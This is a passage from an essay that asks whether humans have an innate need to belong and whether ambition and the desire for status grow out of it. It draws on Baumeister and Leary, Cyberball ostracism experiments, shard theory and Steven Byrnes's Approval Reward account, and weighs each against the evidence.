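7. It doesn't derive from another motive. Infants become attached to the people who care for them long before they could calculate the benefits.
8. It affects many kinds of behaviour. Strangers are less likely to help in an emergency if there are many of them, but in close-knit groups, larger numbers lead to more helping.
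9. It helps to explain things outside psychology. Whether people stay in a cult depends more on the friends they make there than on its doctrines.

The evidence for the first three criteria is good, and some of it is experimental. The evidence for the fourth is mostly correlational, and may reflect illness making it harder to find or keep a partner. The last two are easy to meet because almost everything people do involves other people, which leaves them open to Knight Dunlap's complaint about treating a category of behaviour as a force in the mind. The fifth and seventh criteria are harder to meet and matter more for the argument about goals.

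### Having enough, and finding a replacement

If belonging works like food, people with enough close relationships should lose interest in making more. Baumeister and Leary cited research in which most of the average student's meaningful interactions were with the same six people. Among older women without children, those with more and better company were happier. Time with other people made no such difference for older women with children, who usually had some company already.

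An experiment with children offers a closer comparison with hunger. Jacob Gewirtz and Donald Baer found that praise improved children's performance on a task more if the children had just spent a short time alone. If an adult had just interviewed them and admired everything they said about themselves, further praise had no effect. Later studies replicated the main result and found that children's response to other rewards didn't change. So the desire for approval, at least, can be temporarily satisfied, although these children were not forming lasting relationships.

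Ordinary life is harder to interpret. People who fall in love see less of their friends, which could be because the romance meets the need their friends used to meet, or because they have less time for their friends. Baumeister and Leary acknowledged this problem and called their conclusions about both satiation and substitution tentative.

The Cyberball results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the need to belong can be satiated. Williams reports that exclusion hurts nearly everyone about equally at first, including people who differ in how lonely they are. If the need worked like hunger, a participant with a loving family and six close friends should care little about being left out by two strangers on a screen. Either the need is never really satisfied, or exclusion hurts whether or not it is.

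The evidence on whether one relationship can replace another is also mixed. Divorced people have higher rates of illness, suicide and accidental death, and remarriage seems to reduce or remove the extra risk. The people who remarry may have been healthier to begin with, but a new marriage may also replace what the old one provided. But imprisoned mothers with pretend families still tried hard to keep in touch with their real children, and good friendships did not make up for the harm of a bad marriage.

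Suppose a widow remarries and is as happy and healthy as before. In Baumeister and Leary's terms, her new husband has replaced the old one. But she may still miss her first husband, and being told that her need for company was fully met would not change that. An unlearned need for somebody could explain why she became attached to him, but wanting him in particular is a further desire, which can continue after someone else meets the need. In the same way, the surgeon could stay ambitious after she stops being lonely.

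### Does belonging derive from something else?

People get food, protection, sex and help with moving house from each other, so they might want relationships only for these benefits. Baumeister and Leary claimed that the need to belong is not derived from other motives, but they called this probably the least well supported part of their theory. They argued that a motive that operates in all sorts of circumstances is presumably not derived from another one. That isn't a safe inference, because people also want money in almost all circumstances, mainly for what it buys.

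Studies that separate company from its benefits provide better evidence. Karen Rook compared practical help with companionship and found that companionship may matter more for well-being, except when people need major assistance. Harlow's experiment with cloth and wire mothers is stronger evidence, because he controlled which one gave milk. Together, these studies make it unlikely that the desire for company is only a desire for its benefits. They don't show that the full need for lasting, caring relationships is innate, a claim that Baumeister and Leary themselves called "plausible (but unproven)".

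This difficulty also affects the projection claim. Baumeister and Leary suggested that the desires for power and achievement might partly derive from the need to belong, but testing this is as hard as testing whether the need to belong derives from another motive.

### People who live alone

Baumeister and Leary said it would prove them wrong if many people lived happy, healthy lives in social isolation, or if many people had no reaction when their important relationships were about to change.

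They also discussed three apparent counterexamples. People often refuse to help or cooperate, but they do so less when they feel part of a group. People turn down offers of love, but usually because they already have a partner or find the suitor unsuitable, and many feel guilty about it. Shy people avoid company, but they also smile and nod more when they are in it, as if they were trying to be accepted without taking risks. These replies are convincing, but the cases are fairly easy, because the people in all three may want close relationships very much. Someone who doesn't want them at all would be a better test.

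Christopher Knight walked into the woods of Maine in 1986, at age 20, and lived there alone until his arrest in 2013. He survived by stealing food and supplies from holiday cabins, and later told the journalist Michael Finkel that he had not been lonely. His account is hard to assess, since he had no one to compare himself with and had years to get used to living alone. He also had stolen books and a radio, which may have given him a little company. But if he was telling the truth, at least one person managed without frequent contact or a caring bond for 27 years.

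Religious hermits are less clear counterexamples. A hermit who prays every day believes he is talking to someone who loves him and always will. On Baumeister and Leary's account, belonging depends partly on believing that another cares about you, so the hermit may think he has what they say he needs.

One hermit does not refute a claim about most people, and Baumeister and Leary allowed for an occasional "seriously warped individual" without the need. But if psychologists count everyone who is content alone as warped, no hermit can ever be evidence against the theory. Their test about "many people" is better because it depends on numbers. The evidence so far supports them. Julianne Holt-Lunstad and her colleagues pooled 148 studies in 2010 and found that people with stronger relationships had about 50 per cent higher odds of surviving until the end of the study. But this is an average, and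 a minority could still do perfectly well alone.

Some people who say they don't need others may be mistaken. Mauricio Carvallo and Shira Gabriel (2006) studied people who described themselves as comfortable without close relationships. When these people learned that other participants had accepted them, their mood and self-esteem were higher than those of participants who did not describe themselves that way. They may have been going without something they needed, though people can also enjoy acceptance without needing it.

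Baumeister and Leary cited a study in which introverts with good relationships were as happy as extraverts, so people who want less company than others can still need some. The need seems to be very common but to vary in strength, and it may be almost absent in a few people. This variation, like the differences between strains of mice, is a bigger problem for the projection claim than for premise 2.

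### From distress to drive

Exclusion in Cyberball upsets people, but this alone doesn't show that they have a drive to belong, because they may be upset about something else. Similarly, a man who has just had lunch may be offended if two strangers on a park bench share their sandwiches with everyone except him, even though he isn't hungry.

Williams thinks exclusion threatens control, self-esteem and meaning as well as belonging. Unfairness might also explain why exclusion hurts, since the participant gets less than an equal share of the throws. In the version where catching the ball costs money, the excluded player ends up with more money than the others, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. But people sometimes feel uncomfortable about getting more than their share, so this result doesn't rule out unfairness completely.

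How people act after being excluded might show which need matters most. If they want to belong, they should try to win acceptance, and sometimes they do. In an early experiment by Williams and his students, people who had been excluded in Cyberball were more likely to agree with a majority that was giving wrong answers. But Williams and Eric Wesselmann told some students that nobody in their group wanted to work with them, then had them prepare food for a newcomer who disliked spicy dishes. These students added 14.35 grams of hot sauce on average, compared with 1.75 grams among students who thought everyone had chosen them. The newcomer had not rejected anyone, and giving him food he disliked was unlikely to win his acceptance.

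Williams suggests that excluded people sometimes lash out to regain control or to make others notice them. Wayne Warburton, Williams and Lawrence Cairns tested the idea about control in 2006 by exposing people to unpleasant noise after excluding them. The researchers measured aggression by how much hot sauce people gave. Excluded people who could control when the noise started gave no more than people who had been included, while those who had no control gave much more. Since control over a noise doesn't improve people's relationships, at least some of the reaction to exclusion seems to come from a need for control.

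*Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions*, a meta-analysis of research on exclusion, describes another way to tell the needs apart. If ostracism blocks several needs and other forms of rejection block only belonging, people should react to them differently. The meta-analysis also found that acceptance raised self-esteem, but that rejected people's self-esteem did not differ from that of people who had been neither accepted nor rejected. Most Cyberball experiments compare excluded participants only with included ones, so part of the difference between them may come from the pleasure of being included.

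Belonging is still relevant, but exclusion may well threaten other needs at the same time, so the size of the Cyberball effect doesn't measure the strength of the need to belong. People and animals seek company after going without it, and this is better evidence for a drive.

### Does rejection hurt like a burn?

Williams and his colleagues also argued that exclusion literally hurts. In 2003 they scanned the brains of 13 students playing Cyberball and found that exclusion increased activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in the unpleasantness of physical pain. Nathan DeWall and his colleagues then gave 25 students the painkiller acetaminophen or a placebo for three weeks. When they were excluded from a game of Cyberball, those who had taken the painkiller showed less activity in this region. In a parallel experiment with 62 students, the painkiller also reduced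 the hurt feelings they reported each day.

If the brain uses the same circuits for rejection and injury, evolution may have built social pain on top of an older system, which would support an innate response to exclusion. But the dorsal anterior cingulate is also active when people face conflict or surprise, and people don't expect two strangers to stop throwing them the ball, so the activity could reflect surprise. A drug that reduces hurt feelings might also be dulling emotions in general.

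Choong-Wan Woo and his colleagues (2014) scanned people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up while they felt painful heat on their arms and while they looked at photographs of their former partners. Some of the same brain regions responded to both, but the patterns of activity within them differed, and a program trained to detect one kind of pain did not detect the other. Two of the researchers, Ethan Kross and Tor Wager, had earlier used a similar method and reported an overlap between rejection and physical pain.

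Laetitia Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Nathan Spreng (2021) then pooled 53 brain-imaging studies of Cyberball, with 1,817 participants. They found no reliable activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate. The regions that did respond consistently are more typically active when people think about themselves and others. The strong claim that rejection and injury share the same pain circuitry therefore looks doubtful, though the two may share some mechanisms.

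The need to belong could be innate even if rejection and physical pain don't share circuitry, since hunger is innate and doesn't feel like a burn. Shared circuitry wouldn't have been enough to show that people have a drive to belong, either. Pain teaches people to avoid whatever caused it, so someone who found rejection only painful would have good reason to stay away from other people. If she goes back to them, she must also want something from their company.

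## The wish for status: how a goal could grow from an innate drive

People want others to admire them. They count their upvotes, and some work for decades towards a professorship or a prize. None of these existed when human genes evolved, so a defender of the projection claim has to explain how an innate drive could give people goals that their ancestors could not have had.

Natural selection may well have favoured people who sought status. In a 2016 analysis of non-industrial societies, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi found that high-status men had more reproductive success, and that it mattered little whether their status came from strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. The simplest explanation would be that genes give people a desire for status itself, and people then learn what counts as status where they live.

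### A concept with no fixed address

In 2022 Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that genes probably can't do this. His main example was the fear of death. To make people afraid of death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. That circuit would need a connection to the neurons that represent death. But children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from one child to the next, so genes would have no fixed place to connect the circuit.

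Status raises the same problem. Turner thought genes could not build a circuit that detects when a person believes that someone outranks her or is thinking about her family. They could more easily build one that responds to simple visual patterns, because signals from the eye enter the brain at a predictable place. For example, genes could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to reward, the signal that makes whatever preceded it more likely to recur.

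Perhaps learned concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, and genes could use that location to find them. Turner replied that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit connected to the usual location of the concept "person" would miss its target in them. If that circuit made people care about each other, people born blind should lack the concern it produces. Turner thought it more likely that no such circuit exists. He put the chance that genes can detect several complex thoughts of this kind at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after talking to a colleague, and later lowered it to 3.

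Those figures seem too confident if they are meant to cover indirect routes too. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees and becomes attached to it. Its genes contain no description of its mother, but in the wild that thing is nearly always her. One of Turner's critics cited this process, called imprinting, as an example of how a simple innate detector can pick out the right concept while an animal is still learning it. Turner's argument makes a ready-made desire for status unlikely, but people could still have an innate mechanism that reliably leads them to develop one.

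### A friend's smile

Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, proposed a mechanism called shard theory. They think people are born with fairly simple rewards, and that all their values develop from these through learning. Each value is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates this with a friend's smile:

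1. A woman decides to visit a friend and tells him a joke.
2. He smiles, and the sight of his smile activates her brain's reward system.
3. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to visit and the idea of telling a joke. Turner and Pope call this step credit assignment.
4. The effect generalises, so similar thoughts also become more likely. She might think of inviting him for a walk.
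5. The next time he is nearby, these strengthened thoughts incline her to spend time with him. She now has a "friendship-shard".

The reward changes what she wants, but she doesn't come to want the reward itself. She doesn't have to know that she received it or aim at getting another.

A desire for status could develop in the same way. Someone makes a clever remark in a seminar, the others laugh, and she becomes more inclined to make clever remarks in seminars. An editor praises her essay, and she becomes more inclined to write. After twenty years she has many such inclinations, and an observer who looks at them together might call her a status-seeker. But shard theory by itself doesn't explain why laughter or praise is rewarding.

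### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner and Pope were treating the mind as close to a blank slate. He thought their argument about genes would also imply that genes can't build a heart or a retina, since genes have no access to the finished organ either. But genes build both without needing a blueprint of the result. A genetic variant slightly changes how an organ develops, and if the organ works better, the variant spreads.

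Pope replied that he and Turner were asking how an innate circuit could connect to something a person has learned, not denying that genes can build complicated things. Retinas develop in much the same way in everyone, but a person's idea of status depends on whether she grew up among monks or bankers.

Miller's other argument came from twin studies. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. If identical twins are more alike in some value than fraternal twins are, researchers attribute the difference to genes. In the simplest version,

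heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose scores for how much people want to be famous correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. The heritability is then twice the difference, or 0.40. Subtracting this from 0.45 leaves 0.05 for the family environment that twins share. The remaining 0.55 comes from whatever makes even identical twins differ, including measurement error.

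Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 49 per cent and shared family environment typically had a negligible effect. He put the heritability of both political values and the five major personality traits at about 40 per cent. He thinks these personality traits reflect what people find rewarding, so that extraverts, for example, put more value on company. On life goals, he cited evidence that vocational interests, entrepreneurship and the preference for being one's own boss are heritable.

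These figures describe differences between people, so they do not show that any value is innate. Pope said he had always assumed that genes explain about half the variation in people's values, and that shard theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Genes could affect values by changing how people learn. Nobody is born knowing algebra, but mathematical skill may be heritable because genes affect the initial wiring of the brain regions that later handle mathematics. Similarly, a child who finds smiles more rewarding than other children do, or who is more curious, may end up with different ambitions from theirs.

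Miller also pointed out that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age, whereas he thought shard theory implied that it should fall as experience accumulates. But a learning theory can explain the rise, because as people try more ways of living, they can settle on those that suit their innate rewards. For example, a girl who finds admiration unusually rewarding may grow up in a village with no theatre, but by thirty she and an identical twin raised elsewhere may both have discovered acting.

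Twin studies also can't reveal what a whole culture teaches, because a lesson that every child learns creates no differences between people. The twin figures are good evidence that families don't simply determine their children's values, but they don't show whether the desire for status is itself innate or grows from an innate response to smiles that is stronger in some people than in others.

### Approval as a reward

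In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. One, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and produces rewards. The other, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns about the world from scratch. It is hard to explain how the innate system can respond to what the other has learned. For example, hearing that Xiu finds you cute may feel very different from hearing that Fang does, even though nobody is born with a brain circuit specific to either person.

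Byrnes's first example is the fear of spiders. He thinks the brainstem contains a rough detector for skittering things, which makes a person jittery and draws her attention to the spider. Another part of her brain learns which thoughts go with this reaction, so later the word "spider" or the sight of a web can make her jittery even with no spider present. Without the shift of attention, someone who was daydreaming about a holiday when the spider appeared might learn to fear holidays. The innate reaction becomes attached to a learned concept without genes having to specify where in the brain that concept is.

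People's faces, voices and gaze also trigger innate detectors. Byrnes proposes that when this happens, attention briefly moves away from a person's own bodily feelings. If her cortex represents a feeling at that moment, it is probably the feeling she attributes to the other person. The innate system can then treat it as information about him. If he is a friend and seems pleased, she gets a reward. If he is an enemy, his pleasure is unpleasant to her. Either effect is stronger when the encounter feels important. Leaving out several complications, the idea is roughly this:

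reward = friendliness × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Suppose friendliness is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and the reward is friendliness multiplied by how important the person's opinion feels and how pleased they seem. If a friendly professor's opinion has an importance of 8 and their pleasure is 3, the reward is 24. If a friendly stranger whose opinion has an importance of 2 is equally pleased, the reward is 6. If the professor is an enemy, the reward is −24. Byrnes's nine-year-old son longed for his parents to laugh at his jokes, but hardly cared about impressing a four-year-old who idolised him.

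This explains why people want their friends to be happy. Byrnes uses eye contact to explain why they also want to be admired. The mechanism responds especially strongly when somebody looks at you or comes over to say hello, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want them to be pleased with you in particular. In 2025 Byrnes named this Approval Reward, a hypothesised innate reward that you get when people you like or admire seem to think well of you.

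Byrnes uses it to explain a wide range of behaviour. People seek credit and avoid blame because they want others to feel good about what they have done. They seek prestige because being admired feels good in general. They follow the norms of people who matter to them, which is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. He also thinks it influences which desires people endorse.

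Byrnes thinks pride comes from imagined approval. Picturing a friend's admiration gives a faint version of the reward from actual admiration, and people can do it at any time. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times aday, mostly without noticing. When someone important compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph.

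Byrnes does not think prestige is the real aim behind all this. If he brings Zoe good news, he may look forward to her being happy. She may also admire him a little more, but that need not be why he tells her. He admits that the two explanations predict much the same behaviour.

Some people, such as bullies and tyrants, have status because they are feared rather than admired. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggests that people have an innate drive to feel feared as well as one to feel admired, and that both drives are much stronger in some people than in others.

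### From the stairs to the prize

Suppose a four-year-old girl counts the stairs aloud and gets to fourteen, and her mother looks at her and smiles. On Byrnes's account, her mother's face and gaze trigger innate detectors, the girl registers that her mother is pleased, and she gets a reward. This strengthens the thoughts that came just before, including the ideas of counting and of letting her mother hear it, so the next day she counts the plates.

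After enough of these occasions, just thinking about telling her mother about a sum is pleasant. At school the same thing happens with a teacher. At fifteen she admires an older pupil who solves problems nobody else can, and she starts to imagine what he would think of her solutions. As a doctoral student, she imagines her supervisor reading each proof as she writes it.

Then she hears about a prize judged by mathematicians whose work she has studied for years, and she pictures them reading her thesis and being impressed. Because she has learned to associate the prize with their approval, the thought of winning is rewarding, and she begins to plan for it. Her genes contributed a response to faces and a way of learning from rewards, but everything specific about the goal, including the idea of a prize, came from her experience.

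The story leaves out other rewards that probably mattered, such as the pleasure of satisfying her curiosity. It also only illustrates how the theory would work, and much of the theory is conjecture. Byrnes is very confident about the division into two systems and about innate detectors, but calls his accounts of particular social instincts "much more new and speculative". He proposes that certain groups of neurons represent whether someone is a friend or an enemy, but says that, to his knowledge, nobody has identified them. He suspects they are among the hundreds of small, unstudied groups in the hypothalamus.

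He has also changed his mind about important details. He used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person, but now thinks it depends on how important the encounter feels. In June 2026 he added a note to his earlier post *Valence & Liking / Admiring* advising readers to skip it because his later work had replaced most of it. It is good that he revises his views, but he has mostly tested them against everyday experience, which fits many theories. Like the set point for company, friendliness and importance need independent measurements. Pupil size might help measure importance, since pupils widen when people are aroused. If praise from people who cause more widening is no more motivating, that would count against the theory.

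### Did evolution give people a goal?

The LessWrong post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* borrows a term from AI research, where aligning a system means making it pursue the goals its designers intend. People often use contraception to illustrate how badly evolution aligned humans with reproduction, because many people had sex without having children once they could. The post argues that the desire for status has survived modern life much better. People still recognise status and plan whole careers around it, whether it comes from money, military success or scientific citations.

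Critics objected that natural selection wasn't trying to make people want status, so it could not have succeeded at it. It is easy to find something people want and then call it the target. The author had raised a similar worry in a footnote, and a later reviewer developed it, arguing that people's genes lead them to seek certain things and that "human status" is our name for those things. The reviewer reported no greater desire for grooming after learning that it is a mark of status in some primates.

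The author later called the post badly written and restated its claim that evolution had made status, an abstract concept, into a goal that people use all their intelligence to pursue, even though it had not aligned humans with reproduction. The author contrasted this with men's attraction to women. A man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive, which suggests that he is responding to her appearance and not to her fertility. The wish for status doesn't seem to be a response to a particular set of sights and sounds, since people seek status even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

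Byrnes can explain the forums without an innate concept of status. Approval Reward begins with people who are physically present, and learning extends it to similar situations, including messages from strangers. He also doubts that status-seekers need a single concept of status. Suppose Bob wants to sit with the popular children at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of being a film star. The same innate system may make both ideas attractive, but Bob may never have noticed that they have anything in common. Similarly, someone could plan to eat meat one day and vegetables another without having a general concept of eating.

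The author replied that people pursue prestige in such varied circumstances that a learned concept of it probably guides their planning. That seems likely for some people, such as a politician who compares every job by how much it would impress others. But explaining Bob doesn't require such a concept, and an observer can mistake several related goals for a single one.

Another objection is that status can explain too much. If a man spends the evening with friends, he gains status among them, and if he stays at work, he gains it there. One defender replied that the idea still predicts he will do one of the relatively few things that raise his status. This is a fair reply if someone specifies those things in advance. But when critics mentioned video games and obscure hobbies, the reviewer counted success in these as status too, and broadening the definition this way means the prediction rules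 out less.

People might also learn to want status because it is useful, as money is. Byrnes thinks the drive is innate because people seek status in every culture, but differ within each culture in how much they care about it. If status were simply useful, he would expect nearly everyone to learn to want it. But people also differ in how much they want money, and they have to learn what money is. Better evidence would come from cases where approval brings no practical benefit. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital companions, which would make them feel approved of without giving them any standing among other people.

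### What the mathematician wants

If either shard theory or Byrnes's account is broadly right, the origin reading of the projection claim is true of many ambitions. On either account, the mathematician's wish for the prize began with innate rewards, even though she had to learn what a prize was.

The means reading may also be true of her, but neither theory implies it. A man who loves cake wants the cake itself, although he learned to want it through the reward from sugar. Similarly, she may have learned to want to prove theorems through approval, and proving them may now be a final goal. But Byrnes also thinks people can want to be liked for its own sake. If that is her final goal, the prize may be only a means to it.

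Approval Reward also gives some support to the suggestion that the young surgeon is still seeking her dead aunt's approval. If imagined approval is rewarding, her aunt could still influence her after death. This makes the suggestion testable. Suppose she learns that her aunt falsified patients' records, and comes to despise her for it. Her aunt's imagined approval should then lose most of its appeal. If she wants to be a surgeon as much as before, and has found no one new to impress, her aunt's approval was probably not what motivated her.

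Neither theory implies that a person's goals are nothing but innate drives. Byrnes estimates that describing a person's innate rewards might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. He likes a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and there is no gene for any of these. His innate rewards help explain how he came to like them, but someone who knew only those rewards could not work out that he likes that river.

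The projection claim also puts the need to belong first among the drives, but Byrnes's account doesn't. He thinks loneliness has its own circuit, citing experiments on isolated mice by Liu and her colleagues. Approval Reward is a separate mechanism, and so is the drive to feel feared. A singer admired by thousands of strangers can still go home lonely, which is easier to understand if admiration and company satisfy different needs.

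## The person who wants to excel: is ambition a search for acceptance?

Suppose the mathematician finishes her doctorate, misses the prize, takes a university post and spends nine years on one problem about prime numbers. She says she wants to know whether the theorem is true. If the means reading of the projection claim is right, she is mistaken about herself, because she wants acceptance and hopes to get it through the theorem.

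Baumeister and Leary observed that people prefer achievements that others recognise to solitary ones, and suggested that a wish for relationships may partly explain the need for achievement. They also thought that the need to belong may well drive the need for power, but they did not claim that every ambitious person is seeking acceptance. Leary later went further. In *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging*, Leary and Gabriel (2022) argue that people often pursue success because it raises their "relational value", or how much others value having a relationship with them. They cite students who said they wanted to do well to impress people, gain respect or keep up ties with family and friends. But those students were explaining why they wanted to outperform others, not why they might want to master a subject.

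The wish to have one's work checked could also explain the preference for recognised achievements. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in June 1993. That summer a referee found a gap in it, which Wiles closed in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. A mathematician who cared only about the theorem would still want other people to read her proof, because they might find a mistake.

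Leary's sociometer theory could explain why the mathematician doesn't notice that she is seeking acceptance. In this theory, self-esteem is an internal gauge of how much other people accept us. It falls when we see signs of exclusion, which prompts us to do something about them. If the theory is right, her self-esteem rises when she proves a lemma because people are now more likely to want her around, but she feels it only as pride in being good at mathematics.

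### Enough friends, too few friends, and no audience

If she wants to prove the theorem only to gain acceptance, her ambition should weaken once she has enough acceptance, grow after a rejection, and fade if nobody could ever learn of her success.

Suppose she is happily married, sees her sister every week and has two close friends from graduate school. If she was working for acceptance, she should by now be putting less effort into her theorem. But Andrew Elliot and Harry Reis (2003) found in four studies that adults who felt secure in their close relationships tended to have a stronger need for achievement and less fear of failure. Success may make people more secure, so this doesn't prove that security increases ambition. It does count against the idea that ambition makes up for a shortage of acceptance.

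A possible answer from Leary and Gabriel is that relational value is never settled. A blunder or a scandal can lower it at any time, so even popular people have to keep working to maintain it. That may be true, but it fits badly with Baumeister and Leary's view that the need to belong can be satiated. If the need does subside, a well-loved mathematician's ambition must have some other source, but if it never does, we can't tell from her persistence whether she is seeking acceptance.

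In seven experiments reported in *Satiated With Belongingness?* (2008), Nathan DeWall, Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs made some people feel accepted and others rejected, then gave them tasks that required self-control. Rejected people generally did badly, but not when they believed that the task showed how well they could get along with others. Telling them that doing well was a sign of good health did not help. Accepted people did relatively badly when they thought the task measured social skills, as if they no longer needed to prove they had them. Offering them money restored their performance.

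These experiments are good evidence that a need for acceptance can drive effort, but mainly on tasks that people connect with acceptance. If the mathematician's friends reject her, she would probably work harder on prime numbers only if she thought this would win her friends, which seems unlikely. The tasks were also short, and it is hard to test whether loneliness drives years of effort because researchers can't randomly assign people to be lonely for that long.

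Leary and Gabriel also mention experiments by Jean Twenge and Baumeister in which people who felt excluded behaved more materialistically and even greedily. They take this as a sign that people pursue wealth to win acceptance. But a person who has given up on others might also want money in order to depend on them less.

Leary and Gabriel try to show the link between achievement and acceptance by asking readers to imagine that excellence suddenly led to indifference, lower respect or ostracism. People would probably want to achieve less. But if eating apples led to ostracism, people would eat fewer apples, and that wouldn't show they had been eating them to make friends. A fairer test would remove the social rewards of success without adding a punishment, for example by keeping the success secret.

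Some mathematicians work in secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had recently joined the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found the method of encryption now known as RSA. Three researchers in the United States published the same method four years later and became famous, while the agency kept his work secret until 1997. People who take such jobs know that the public may never hear of their best ideas. But their colleagues do, so they still have an audience, though a smaller one.

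Experiments on group work give mixed results. People work harder when others can monitor their individual contributions, which suggests that the audience matters. But Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty (1982) found that people who thought they could make a unique contribution to their group did not slack off, even when nobody would know which contribution was theirs. They may still have enjoyed imagining getting credit for it, as Byrnes's Approval Reward would predict.

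### Respect without friendship

Suppose the mathematician's department admires her, but nobody asks her to lunch. She has status but little belonging. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because she seems able to help them reach their goals. Status differs from power, which lets her make people comply whether they respect her or not.

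A review of studies from several fields concluded that the desire for status does not derive from the need to belong. In every study that measured both status and acceptance, status still predicted outcomes such as well-being and self-esteem after the researchers controlled for acceptance. But if a questionnaire measures acceptance only roughly, some of the apparent benefit of status could come from acceptance.

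The ways people seek status are more convincing evidence, because some of them make people less accepted. People seeking status avoid asking for help, although asking can make others like them more. In one study, people trying to be liked did not promote themselves, and people who did promote themselves were not better liked. In another, the desire for status predicted how overconfident people were in their abilities, while the need to belong did not.

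Status is also competitive in a way that friendship need not be. The members of a department can all like each other and feel that they belong, but only one of them can be the most respected. *Striving for superiority* reports a laboratory experiment with 226 participants in which people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it.

Respect also doesn't seem to satisfy the desire for more of it. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen told randomly chosen negotiators that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These negotiators became more concerned about whether the other side respected them. If they had wanted respect only as a sign of acceptance, we might have expected them to relax.

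Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, tested sociometer theory against their rival hierometer theory, in which self-esteem also tracks status and so helps people judge when to compete for a higher position. They pointed out that earlier evidence for the sociometer had often mixed up acceptance and status. For example, one list of events meant to measure acceptance included dropping out of college and getting into an honour society.

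To separate status from acceptance, they gave students a bogus 90-item test and then random feedback about their futures. Some students learned that they had scored around the 90th percentile for status, so people would admire them and value their ideas. Others learned that they had scored around the 35th, so people would tend to overlook them. Each student also got a high or low score for inclusion, which predicted whether people would like her and enjoy her company. In the larger of two experiments, 259 students then rated how they felt about themselves from 1 (very bad) to 8 (very good). The averages were:

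| | High inclusion | Low inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High status | 6.87 | 4.94 |
| Low status | 4.37 | 3.94 |

Expecting respect and expecting affection each made students feel better, as in the smaller experiment with 104 students. But students who expected respect without affection felt better than those who expected affection without respect. Among students who had read that people would keep their distance from them, the promise of status raised the average by one point. It is very unlikely that they were pleased because they thought status would make people like them, since they had read in their test results that it wouldn't.

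However, the students thought the test partly measured intelligence. Those given high status scores were told that others would see them as competent, so they may have been pleased to learn that they were clever. That would also be a problem for sociometer theory, but it wouldn't show that self-esteem tracks status. The experiments also measured how the students felt about themselves, not what they would work for, and a person can enjoy admiration without having spent nine years pursuing it.

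In later work, Leary and Gabriel distinguish status from acceptance more sharply. They suggest asking whether people would value a relationship just as much if the other person lost her money, skills or connections. If not, they value what she provides rather than the person herself, and what she provides is what earns status. Most of the recognition a mathematician gets for a theorem is of this kind. Her colleagues may want to hear about her proof without wanting to be her friends. So an ambitious person's search for recognition doesn't by itself show that she is trying to belong.

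### Power, competence and a new pyramid

The claim that the desire for power comes from the need to belong rests more on argument than on experiments. Baumeister and Leary took the argument from a 1962 article by the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who thought that lovers and rulers are both trying to escape loneliness. Lovers try to merge two wills into one, while rulers impose their will on others. Morgenthau added that power often fails to end rulers' loneliness, so they also demand that their subjects love them.

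Some rulers may well be like this. But if power so often leaves people lonely, those who want it only for company should lose interest when they find this out. Many remain interested. They may be slow to learn the lesson, or they may want something else from power, such as getting their way.

The psychologist David McClelland treated achievement, power and affiliation (the wish for friendly relations) as separate motives. He asked people to write stories about ambiguous pictures and counted how often each theme came up, assuming that people write more about what they want. McClelland and Richard Boyatzis (1982) studied the careers of managers at the American telephone company AT&T. Among those in non-technical jobs, the managers who had risen furthest after eight and sixteen years tended to have written stories that showed a fairly strong wish for power, a good deal of self-restraint and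 little interest in affiliation. If they had wanted power because they were lonely, their stories would probably have shown more interest in affiliation.

McClelland's work doesn't show that these motives are innate. He thought upbringing affected the strength of the achievement motive, and in the 1960s he helped run courses in India meant to strengthen it in businessmen. An ambition can be independent of the need to belong and still be largely learned.

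Edward Deci and Richard Ryan do propose three innate needs in their self-determination theory: autonomy (acting willingly and not under pressure), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness, which is close to the need to belong. On their account, the mathematician may love her work because she chose it and is good at it. Status isn't on their list, and some studies have linked a strong desire for wealth or fame with poorer psychological health. Anderson and colleagues reply that wealth, power and good looks are different from respect, which does predict well-being.

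In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010), Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues revised Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which had self-actualisation, the fulfilment of one's potential, at the top. Their version runs from bodily needs through self-protection, affiliation and status to finding a mate, keeping a mate and raising children. They removed self-actualisation as a separate need, partly because creative work can win status and attract mates. This might explain why people evolved to enjoy such work, but, as with the father and his feverish daughter, that doesn't establish what the mathematician wants when she does it.

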